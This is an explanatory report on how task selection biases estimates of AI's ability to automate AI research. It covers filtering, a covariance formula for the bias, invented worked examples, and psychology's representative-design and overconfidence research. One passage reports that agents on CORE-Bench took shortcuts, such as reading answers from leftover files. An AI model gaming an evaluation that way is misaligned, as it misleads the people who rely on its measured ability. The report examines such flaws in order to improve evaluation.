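# Task selection and bias in estimates of how far AI can automate AI research

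## What is being estimated, and where the tasks come from

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building better AI systems, from choosing a direction to running experiments and reporting the results. AI systems now do part of this work, and forecasters, companies and governments want to know how large a part. To estimate this, evaluators usually give an AI system a set of research tasks, count how many it completes, and generalize from that count to research work as a whole. This generalization holds only if the test tasks resemble the work researchers do, but test builders have practical reasons to prefer unusual ones.

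Estimates of how far AI can automate AI research matter for safety decisions because AI companies have begun to include this automation in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for AI doubling the speed of progress (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If an estimate is too low, powerful systems could arrive before the safeguards are ready, and if it is too high, money and precautions could go toward an acceleration that has not happened.

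### What "a share of AI research" means

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "automation" for any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from a system that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that handle every stage. A statement such as "AI can automate 40% of AI research" therefore needs to specify what the 40% is a share of, which could be kinds of task, working hours or the value of the results. These shares can differ widely. In 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers, who described forming hypotheses as fast, implementing them as slow, and both as crucial. Six of eight predicted that an AI able to implement and debug sample experiments on its own would automate a substantial fraction of their hours. Such a system could take over most of researchers' working hours while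 humans still chose what to try.

In this report, the target population of tasks is all the tasks a claim covers, such as everything one AI company's researchers do in a year. Deciding whether to try a new training recipe on a larger model is one task in it. The task set is the collection of tasks used to test the system. A typical one is rerunning a published paper's code and reporting the main result. A filter is a rule that keeps some candidate tasks and drops others. For example, "the code must finish within 45 minutes" excludes retraining a model overnight.

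An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it can investigate why a training run crashed by reading the logs, changing the code, restarting the run and checking the result. Automatic scoring means that a program grades the work instead of a person. If the task is to train a small language model to predict text better, a script can measure the finished model's error on text it has not seen.

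Selection bias is the difference that the filters cause between average success on the task set and average success on the target population. It can be positive or negative.

### Why nobody tests the whole job

Cost is the most obvious constraint on task selection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built seven machine-learning research tasks by hand for a 2024 test suite and collected 71 attempts by 61 experts to find out how well people do on them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one new model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. Long tasks are the most expensive to set up because someone must first pay skilled people to do them. In its January update, METR (2026) had 31 tasks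 of eight hours or more, but it had timed humans on only five and used estimates for the rest. In July, METR (2026) noted that most other benchmarks of AI R&D have no human comparison, or have one only at 8 or 40 hours.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the work happens inside a handful of companies. Anthropic gave outside evaluators deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

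Until recently, nobody had published a detailed list of the tasks in the whole job. The nearest thing was O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Its closest entry, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

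### Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, is a first attempt to fill that gap. It divides the workflow of a frontier AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's own use of agents by this taxonomy, briefly describes each phase. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. "Design" covers research ideas and engineering specifications, and "build" covers code and datasets. "Run" covers training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users. "Analyze" covers experiments, models, deployment and outside work, and "communicate" covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. The taxonomy divides "run", for example, into monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the public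 service reliable, then divides each of these into tasks.

Denain, Kwon and Ho then rated every task for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as a lookup or polish on a write-up |
| 2 | Real speed-ups on parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the work under close human direction |
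| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, with a human supervising and approving |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

They compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and they call the ratings quite subjective. The essay appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI says gives its authors' views, not necessarily the organisation's. The authors ask readers to report missing or wrongly described tasks. They also expect the list to become outdated. For example, human researchers write memos to each other, but AI systems with other ways of communicating may never need to. Future systems might even make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list based on human workflows would then miss what matters.

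A further limit comes from how they divide the list. They split a task wherever its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times, and they split more finely where a task calls for research taste. This is sensible for tracking, but it makes "the fraction of tasks automated" depend on how the tasks are divided. Splitting one hard-to-automate judgement into five entries lowers the fraction without any change in how research is done. A plain count also gives a task that fills half the week the same weight as one that comes up twice a year. The taxonomy is therefore useful for showing what the target population contains, but poor for measuring it. They intend it partly as a guard against what they call streetlighting, the habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

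### What makes a task easy to test

A test builder can use a reproducible result as an answer key. If the same code produces a different number each time, the builder cannot tell whether an agent made a mistake or ran the code correctly and got a different number. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers, took its tasks from CodeOcean, where researchers deposit code packaged with everything needed to run it.

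Short runs matter because evaluations repeat each task. METR runs each of its tasks six times per model, so a task that takes a day requires six days of machine time per model. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) relies on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning problems in which the agent gets 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and the five research tasks of *ResearchGym* (2026) can also run on one. Clean data give every agent the same starting point and rule out corrupt files as the reason an agent failed. Each AIRS-Bench problem comes with its dataset, its metric and the best published value.

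One reason to choose tasks that a program can check is that the program can grade a thousand runs overnight by the same standard, which a panel of experts cannot do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) surveys earlier experiments on AI doing AI research and has a separate class for automatically verifiable tasks. Fairness also affects which tasks are used. METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that humans and machines face the same problem, and it acknowledges that this makes the tasks much "cleaner" than real work.

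The same tendency appears well outside AI research. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples are management tasks. They attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", especially the convenience of tasks with clear written instructions and easily verified success.

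Developers can also train models on tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. This is a reason to expect higher scores on checkable tasks, even before anyone has measured the difference.

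### One project, four filters

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that near-duplicate documents in the training data make the company's models worse at long programming tasks. She has to compete with two other proposals for computing time. She decides what counts as a near-duplicate, plans a comparison at three model sizes, and writes code to find the duplicates. She gathers documents from four internal sources, which use different formats and contain a lot of junk. The small models train overnight. The largest takes three weeks on a shared cluster, and on the ninth day its error jumps and somebody has to decide whether to stop the run. The cleaned data help the small models but have no effect on the middle-sized one, so she has to work out whether the difference is noise, a bug or a real effect of size. Then she writes up the results and argues about whether the next big model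 should use the method.

The reproducibility filter removes the contest for computing time, because nobody can restage that month's rivals and the people in the room. It also removes the ninth day if a faulty chip caused the jump. The limit on running time removes the three-week run and probably the middle-sized one, leaving the overnight runs, perhaps shortened to an hour. The demand for clean data removes the gathering of documents, since a test builder would use a tidy public dataset instead. Automatic scoring removes the write-up and the argument that follows it, as well as the puzzle about noise, bugs and size, which has no answer key.

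Two tasks remain. In the first, the agent is given a dataset and a definition of "near-duplicate" and must write code that removes the duplicates and passes a set of checks. In the second, it must train a small model on the result until the model's error falls below a set value. Both are real research work, and they may well have filled most of her hours. But even these have changed, because she had to come up with the definition of a near-duplicate herself, whereas the test builder supplies it to the agent. Filtering can therefore remove part of the work within a task as well as whole tasks.

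Actual benchmarks are often less severe than this. AIRS-Bench gives the agent no starting code and expects it to generate ideas, analyse its experiments and refine them. It therefore includes some design and analysis, although someone else chose the problem and the metric. Builders can also use human graders. One task in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the results themselves, as Newsroom America reported.

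### Three faults that are not selection bias

Benchmarks go wrong in other ways too, and critics tend to conflate them. The best-known problem is leaked answers. If a test's problems and solutions are in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for abandoning a widely used set of software engineering tasks. New problems fix this, even if they are of exactly the same kind as the old ones.

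OpenAI's other reason was that some tasks were scored wrongly. It examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. These tasks, about a sixth of the whole benchmark, made models look worse than they were. Scoring errors can also make models look better. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed agents' logs on the hardest level of CORE-Bench and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left over from an earlier run.

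An estimate based on too few tasks is imprecise. METR's January update put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR raised its number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the top of that interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

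Adding tasks that pass through the same filters makes an estimate more precise but does not reduce its selection bias. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that a small, well-sampled set can be more valid than a large one, and reports that 27.0% of the benchmarks it covers used convenience sampling, while 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. When METR moved to a larger task suite in January, its intervals narrowed, but its estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had added them without rigid selection criteria. The change was within the margin of error, but it led METR to stress the importance of defining which distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

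These faults often occur together in one test. In April METR (2026) assessed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model quickly, as evidence about AI R&D. One problem it listed is leakage, since useful ideas may already be in the training data of the AI models being tested. The other problems concern selection: the public record contains only ideas that worked, the model trained in the speedrun has 124 million parameters while frontier systems have 100 billion or more, and pretraining is only one part of AI R&D.

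Nadgir and colleagues corrected the errors in CORE-Bench, closed the shortcuts and added ten new tasks by the original process. The best agent then solved all 39 tasks, and the next four each solved 38. Scores were also near-perfect on a further 19 tasks, mostly from other fields, so the choice of disciplines had probably not inflated the result by much. But the corrected benchmark still draws on code that somebody had already verified would run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) identifies this as a "clear selection bias" towards projects that are already reproducible. Correcting the answer key does not show how the same agents would do with a paper whose code is broken.

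## How a filter changes an average success rate

Leaving out papers with broken code changes an agent's average score only if the agent would have done better or worse on those papers than on the others. If it would have done equally well on both, dropping even nine papers in ten would not change the average.

### The formula for the bias

Let p be the agent's probability of success on a task in the target population, and let S equal 1 if the task passes the filters and 0 if it does not. Multiplying p by S turns the dropped tasks into zeros, so the sum of p × S over the whole population is the sum of the success probabilities in the task set. The sum of S is the number of tasks in the set. Mean success on the task set is the first sum divided by the second, or E(pS) / E(S), where E means the average over the whole population. Subtracting the true mean, E(p), gives the selection bias:

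E(pS) / E(S) − E(p) = [E(pS) − E(p) × E(S)] / E(S) = Cov(p, S) / P(S = 1)

Cov(p, S) is the covariance of success and selection. It is positive if the tasks that pass the filters are, on average, easier for this agent than the tasks that fail them, negative if they are harder, and zero if the two groups are equally hard. P(S = 1) is the share of the population that passes. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same expression for surveys and traces it to Hartley and Ross (1954).

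The bias depends on how unevenly the filters treat easy and hard tasks. A stricter filter does not necessarily produce more bias, even though the share of tasks that pass is in the denominator. If a builder discards a random half of the tasks that passed, the covariance and the share both halve, so the bias stays the same.

### An invented example

Suppose the target population is 1,000 research tasks of four kinds, and the filters favour clean data and short running times.

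| Kind of task | Tasks in the population | Success probability | Tasks the filters keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and short | 200 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Clean and long | 200 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Messy and short | 300 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Messy and long | 300 | 0.2 | 0 |

The agent would complete 160 + 100 + 150 + 60 = 470 tasks on average across the whole population, so the true mean is 0.47. It would complete 80 + 10 + 15 = 105 of the 150 tasks in the task set, so its mean there is 0.70. The bias is 0.23, so an evaluator who sees only the task set will report that the agent can do 70% of research tasks when it can do 47%.

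The formula gives the same answer. The average of p × S over the population is 105 / 1,000 = 0.105. The product of the averages of p and S is 0.47 × 0.15 = 0.0705. The covariance is the difference, 0.0345, and dividing it by the average of S gives 0.0345 / 0.15 = 0.23.

The error comes entirely from the mix of tasks, since each measurement is correct but clean short tasks are a fifth of the population and two-thirds of the task set. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, describe the same problem for models that help doctors make decisions. If a model makes more errors on the kinds of patient that are more common in the hospital than in the test data, its average on the test data overstates how well it will perform there.

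### Why a bigger task set does not help

Ten times as many tasks from the same filters would still average 0.70. With one attempt per task, the usual 95% interval would narrow from about 0.63–0.77 to about 0.68–0.72, and neither interval contains 0.47. More attempts at each task would not help either, because they only make the estimate more precise for the tasks already in the set.

Meng rewrites the bias as a product of three factors:

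bias = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between success and selection, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, and f is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation of p, σ, measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the example the three factors are 0.46, 2.38 and 0.21, and their product is again 0.23.

A correlation of 0.46 is large, but it would fall to 0.04 if the same 150 tasks came from a population of 100,000 with the four kinds in the same proportions. Almost every task of every kind would then be outside the set, yet the bias would still be 0.23. So when a task set is a tiny part of its population, as any set of AI research tasks is likely to be, a correlation that looks negligible can accompany a serious bias.

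Meng expresses the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample with the same expected squared error. In the example it is less than one, because the 150 filtered tasks miss the true mean by 0.23, while a single task drawn at random, with its success probability measured exactly, would typically miss it by 0.21.

Real surveys show losses nearly as extreme. Meng used a large survey from around the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeats the analysis for 2024 and finds that the effective sample size was more than 99% below the actual one in the biggest states.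 Meng concludes that more data makes us surer of a wrong answer, because the usual margin of error shrinks as the sample grows while the bias stays.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the same effect on data about AI systems. They used conversations in which people had graded every response, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others. When a sample included 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and grade was only 0.029. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

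Random sampling avoids this because a task's chance of selection doesn't depend on its difficulty. According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), the correlation under random sampling shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the population size, but other samples have no such guarantee. An evaluator needs some information about the tasks the filters dropped to work out the correlation, because every task in the task set has S = 1.

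### Filters that lower the score

Filtering out messy tasks usually raises the average success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, rated tasks on 16 messiness factors, such as novelty and limited resources, and found much lower success on the messier ones. Filtering out long tasks usually raises the average too, because agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

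But test builders also have a reason to filter in the other direction, because a task that every model solves cannot help tell models apart. In a January note on the limits of its time horizon measure, METR (2026) acknowledged that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. Dropping only the 200 clean short tasks from the 1,000 in the example would leave 800 with a mean success rate of 0.39, a bias of −0.08. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this kind of filter on language-understanding questions, removing those that an existing model could answer. The stronger that model was, the lower all the other models scored on the remaining questions.

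Some filters barely change the average success rate. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, kept only tasks whose descriptions contained certain kinds of information. Its builders found that the tasks they kept were no easier than the ones they dropped. But they started with tasks from two existing benchmarks, which had already been filtered, so their comparison covers only the last filter.

A test can also change the tasks it keeps. The formula assumes that p is the same for a task in the test as for that task at work, but it often differs. It rises if the test builder supplies a definition that a researcher would have had to invent, and falls if the agent has no colleague to ask or project history to read. The total error is the selection bias plus the average of these changes over the kept tasks. In the example, if working alone lowered p by 0.10 on every task in the set, the agent's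 score would be 0.60, and the total error would fall from 0.23 to 0.13 because the drop would partly cancel the selection bias.

METR (2026) found an example of this in March when it asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR does not treat this result as a limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments.

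Tasks that nobody has solved are harder to judge. Suppose an agent solves 54 of 100 tasks and no system has ever solved 10 of the other 46. Dropping those 10 raises the score from 0.54 to 0.60. If their tests reject every correct answer, 0.60 is right, because a task with a broken answer key is not part of the research work that the claim covers. If they are open problems that researchers work on, 0.54 is right and the filter has added a bias of 0.06. Somebody has to look at the tasks to tell which it is, so a rule based only on scores is risky. In a mathematical analysis of time-horizon curves, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that dropping the tasks that all or none of the other models solve generally creates selection bias.

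### Level, ranking and trend

An evaluator may want to know how much of the work an agent can do, which of two agents is better, or how fast agents are improving. A filter can make the answer to one of these questions unreliable and leave the others usable.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) make this point about a COVID-19 survey they helped run. The survey collected about 250,000 responses a week, but it overestimated vaccination so badly that critics judged it no better than a random sample of 20 people for estimating the national rate. Yet a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on one difficult date.

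Rankings of AI agents can be similarly robust. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to recover the results of eight agent benchmarks from small subsets of their tasks. With the best selection method, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under every test condition. Predictions of the scores were much less reliable, and the share of variation they explained fell from 90% to 54% in the worst condition. Ndzomga argues that rankings are also safer than scores as evidence of general ability, because benchmark tasks are a convenience sample, and any resulting distortion that stretches or shifts every score equally does not change the ranking.

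That argument works only if the distortion is the same for every agent, and comparing a subset with the benchmark it came from cannot show whether this is so. Suppose a second agent in the invented example succeeds on 0.7 of the clean short tasks and 0.4 of the messy long ones, and matches the first agent on the rest. It scores 0.63 on the task set, below the first agent's 0.70, but 0.51 over the whole population, above the first agent's 0.47. The ranking reverses because the filters removed every task on which the second agent is better.

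For trends, the question is whether the bias changes over time. In these invented figures the true success rate rises by 0.10 a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Score with a constant bias of 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Score with a bias that grows from 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
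| Score with a bias that shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The bias a filter causes can change even when the filter does not. Reinhart and Tibshirani give a simple model with two equal groups of people, in which the second group is half as likely to be vaccinated and, in one version, a quarter as likely to answer the survey. Each person's chance of answering stays the same. As the true vaccination rate rises from 15% to 60%, the survey result rises from 18% to 72%, so the bias grows from 3 percentage points to 12.

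The gap can also narrow as agents improve, even if the task set stays the same. Suppose a later agent in the 1,000-task example succeeds on all the clean short tasks and its success rate rises by 0.3 on each of the other kinds. The true mean rises by 0.28, to 0.75, but the score on the task set rises by only 0.23, to 0.93, because most of the set is clean short tasks, which had less room for improvement. A benchmark close to its maximum score can therefore understate how much agents have improved, even though it still overstates their ability.

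In the vaccination model, the survey result is always 1.2 times the true value, so the measured percentage growth is still correct. Similarly, a constant multiplying error in time horizons does not affect how long they take to double, which is what forecasters mainly care about. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen or browser were about 50 times shorter than in other domains but doubled at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. But the doubling times of other domains ranged from about 3 months for competition mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. A trend from one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another kind until somebody has measured both.

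METR's March study of code changes shows that a gap between two success rates is much easier to establish than a difference in how fast they rise. After METR adjusted for how often maintainers rejected human-written changes, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI-written changes was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference in growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap comes from grading, since both measures used the same tasks, but estimates of how selection bias changes over time face the same shortage of data.

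### How much each task counts

The true mean of 0.47 counts every task equally. A claim about researchers' hours needs a mean weighted by hours instead. If short tasks take one hour and long ones ten, the population contains 5,500 hours of work, and the tasks that the agent would complete account for 1,910 of them, or 0.35. For a claim about the value of the results, the mean depends on which tasks are worth most. If the messy short tasks are quick decisions about what to try next, each worth ten times as much as any other task, the true mean is 0.49. The score of 0.70 is therefore too high by 0.23, 0.35 or 0.21, depending on whether the evaluator meant the share of tasks, hours or value.

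Weighting tasks by w instead of counting them equally changes the true mean by Cov(p, w) / E(w), which is the bias formula with w in place of S. The weighting therefore matters only if the agent does better or worse on tasks with more weight. According to METR's January note, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, so weighting those jobs by price would hardly change the average.

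If an evaluator reports success separately for each kind of task, readers can apply their own weights. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) treats this as a test design choice between aiming for one average over a mix of tasks fixed in advance and keeping a separate guarantee for each kind so that others can reweight the results. Reweighting cannot account for a kind of task that the filters removed completely, such as the long, messy tasks in the example.

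Either way, the evaluator has to define the target first. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) calls for evaluators to state in writing what counts as one observation, which population it comes from and which period the claim covers. In its legal research example, one observation is a single logged request, with one request per client file, over six months of work. A company making a claim about its own AI research could define an observation as one task from its project logs, the population as the tasks of all research staff, and the period as one calendar year, with tasks weighted by hours.

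## Representative design: the argument from psychology and its test

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that experimenters should choose test situations as carefully as they choose participants. He made the case most fully in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), the first half of which he had circulated in 1947. In his view, a study that samples people but hand-picks situations supports conclusions about other people only in those situations. He proposed representative design, in which the experimenter samples situations from the setting that the conclusion is about.

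### Many judges, few faces

Brunswik's examples came from research on whether people can judge intelligence from appearance. In one study, 274 judges rated only 12 children. Another psychologist cited a newspaper story about a crowd that could not tell a railroad president from a "feeble-minded" criminal when both sat on a stage. A larger crowd would have given a more exact result for those two people, but little information about how well anyone could judge other pairs.

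In his own version, Brunswik showed 25 judges photographs of 46 army students. The judges' ratings of intelligence had almost no correlation with the ratings the students gave each other. He also correlated the judges' ratings of intelligence with their ratings of another trait. The correlation was 0.62 for the pooled ratings, with a standard error of 0.09 for a new set of faces, and averaged 0.57 for individual judges, with a standard error of 0.04 for a new set of judges. He suspected that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, because people are probably more alike than situations are.

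### Factors pulled apart

Hand-picking situations also changes how their features correlate. In a classic experiment, people compare the lengths of two objects at the same distance from the eye. The longer object always casts the longer image on the retina, so the experimenter cannot tell whether people respond to the length of the object or of the image. Brunswik called such variables artificially tied. Factorial designs combine every level of each factor with every level of the others equally often, which forces the correlation between factors to zero. Outside the laboratory, the correlation is usually between these two extremes.

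To find out how object size and retinal image size are related in daily life, Brunswik had an assistant stop a student at random moments in her routine and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The assistant then measured the object and its distance. In the 93 situations that Brunswik analysed, object size and retinal image size had a correlation of 0.70. When he excluded objects smaller than 10 centimetres, the correlation fell to 0.14, so one simple filter removed most of it. The student's estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with true size, although Brunswik noted that the wide range of sizes helped. The largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so even an error by a factor of three had little effect on the correlation.

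A later experiment on livestock experts suggests that artificial combinations of features can change how people make judgements. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes how seven experts rated 64 written descriptions of pigs, which combined 11 features factorially. According to statistical models of their ratings, each expert used 9 to 11 features for the descriptions, but fewer than three when rating photographs of eight real pigs. The natural correlations between a pig's features may explain part of this difference, but eight pigs are also too few for a model to detect many effects.

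Dhami and colleagues found nine comparisons of people's judgements in representative and unrepresentative conditions. Six showed differences and three did not. The researchers call the evidence mixed, partly because the studies used such different methods.

### What "ecological validity" first meant

Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean how well a cue predicts the thing it stands for. In a photograph, for example, objects higher in the picture tend to be farther away. Brunswik reports preliminary work by his student Stanford Seidner, who found a correlation of about 0.6 between height in the picture and real distance, but only about 0.2 between a spot's brightness and its distance. Both figures are rough, since Seidner had only 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue.

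During the Second World War, military medical examiners tested recruits' depth perception by asking them to line up rods at equal depth, in a setting that removed nearly every depth cue except the difference between the two eyes' views. The scores had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth when landing an aircraft. Brunswik thought this was to be expected, because pilots rely on almost entirely different cues when landing.

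"Ecological validity" has since come to mean realism. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), for example, use it in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* to mean the extent to which measurements represent how people use AI models in practice. Dhami and colleagues regret the change because it conflates two questions. In Brunswik's sense, a passed test suite is a cue, and its ecological validity is how well it predicts that the code is good enough to use. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed is evidence about this validity. Whether the coding tasks are typical of programmers' work is a separate question, about representative design. Even an entirely realistic task can be of a kind that programmers rarely do.

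### The overconfidence experiments

The best test of Brunswik's argument came from research on overconfidence. In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions by choosing between two options, and state how sure they are of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they get right. By 1990 psychologists had found overconfidence so often, and failed so often to reduce it, that many considered it a stable fault in human reasoning.

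Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the questions were the problem. They proposed that people who do not know an answer rely on cues whose reliability they have learned from experience. To judge which of two West German cities is larger, for example, someone might choose the one with a team in the top football league. In pairs where only one city had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. A person who had learned this would be 91% confident in the choice and, on randomly chosen pairs of this kind, right 91% of the time.

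But quiz writers like questions that catch people out. They are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than whether Berlin or Rome is. Suppose a quiz contains nine pairs in which the football cue gives the right answer and nine in which it gives the wrong one. The same person would still be 91% confident but get only half right. They would appear overconfident by 41 percentage points, even though their confidence was exactly right for German cities in general.

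To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the official list of 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and used all 300 possible pairs as questions. They also took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets.

| Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
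| 50 selected general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| 300 pairs of randomly drawn cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |

Confidence differed by only 4 points between the sets, while accuracy differed by almost 19. The researchers also warned half the students about overconfidence, which had no detectable effect. They offered half the students a chance to win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne, which made overconfidence slightly worse.

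The students seem to have known what quizzes are usually like. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had answered correctly. Their average estimate was about one answer too low for the general-knowledge questions and about nine too low for the city questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people base such estimates on their past results in tests, which usually contain tricky questions.

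In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued more broadly that most supposed errors in reasoning about probability do not violate probability theory.

### Was it only difficulty?

Some critics attributed the result to difficulty, because the city questions were easier and researchers already knew that overconfidence tends to be greater on harder questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by picking 50 city questions that were individually as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and overconfidence returned. This shows that the subject matter was not responsible for the result, but it is weaker evidence against the difficulty explanation, because they had selected those questions for how often the students got them wrong.

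Their second experiment, with 97 new students and a new random sample of cities, also complicates the claim that random sampling eliminates overconfidence. Students who rated their confidence on a scale from 0% to 100% were overconfident by 3.7 points on the city questions, about three standard errors above zero. Those who used a scale from 50% to 100% were overconfident by 1.8 points. On the selected questions, the two groups were overconfident by 14.4 and 16.4 points, respectively, so random sampling removed most of the overconfidence but perhaps not all of it.

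Other researchers provided better evidence on difficulty. Peter Juslin had independently made the same prediction, and he and his colleagues replicated the result in several studies from 1993 on. Dhami and colleagues report that Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed 130 sets of overconfidence data in 2000. In that review, overconfidence was pronounced with selected questions and close to zero on average with representative ones, and the difference remained after controlling for difficulty.

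Anders Winman found a similar pattern in hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe after the fact that they would have predicted an outcome. In one experiment, 14 of 20 participants did better in hindsight than in foresight on selected questions, but only 3 of 20 did on representative ones.

Sampling does not always matter this much. James Cutting and colleagues compared representative and selected stimuli in visual perception and found little or no difference. This fits the covariance formula for selection bias, in which the bias depends on how strongly selection is related to the outcome. Quiz writers choose questions partly because people get them wrong, so a large effect is unsurprising in quizzes. The filters used to select AI research tasks are often related to success too.

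### Test items as a random sample

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark applied a statistical version of Brunswik's point to research on language. In a typical experiment, researchers might time people judging whether sentences such as "A daisy is a flower" and "A daisy is a plant" were true. They treated the participants as a sample but analysed the words as if they were the whole language. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. As Dhami and colleagues recount, he argued that many published differences might apply only to the words the researchers happened to use. Later statisticians disputed his correction method, but the problem is easy to show for AI agents.

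Suppose an evaluator draws m tasks at random from a large population and runs an agent k times on each. The squared standard error of the average score is

σ² / m + v / (m × k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of success probability between tasks, and v is the average variance of a single run on one task, p(1 − p). More runs per task shrink only the second term. With the mix of tasks in the earlier 1,000-task example, σ is 0.21 and v is 0.205. If an evaluator draws 50 tasks and runs each six times, the 95% margin is about ±0.05 from variation between runs alone, and about ±0.08 for the whole population of tasks. With 100 runs per task, the margins are ±0.01 and ±0.06.

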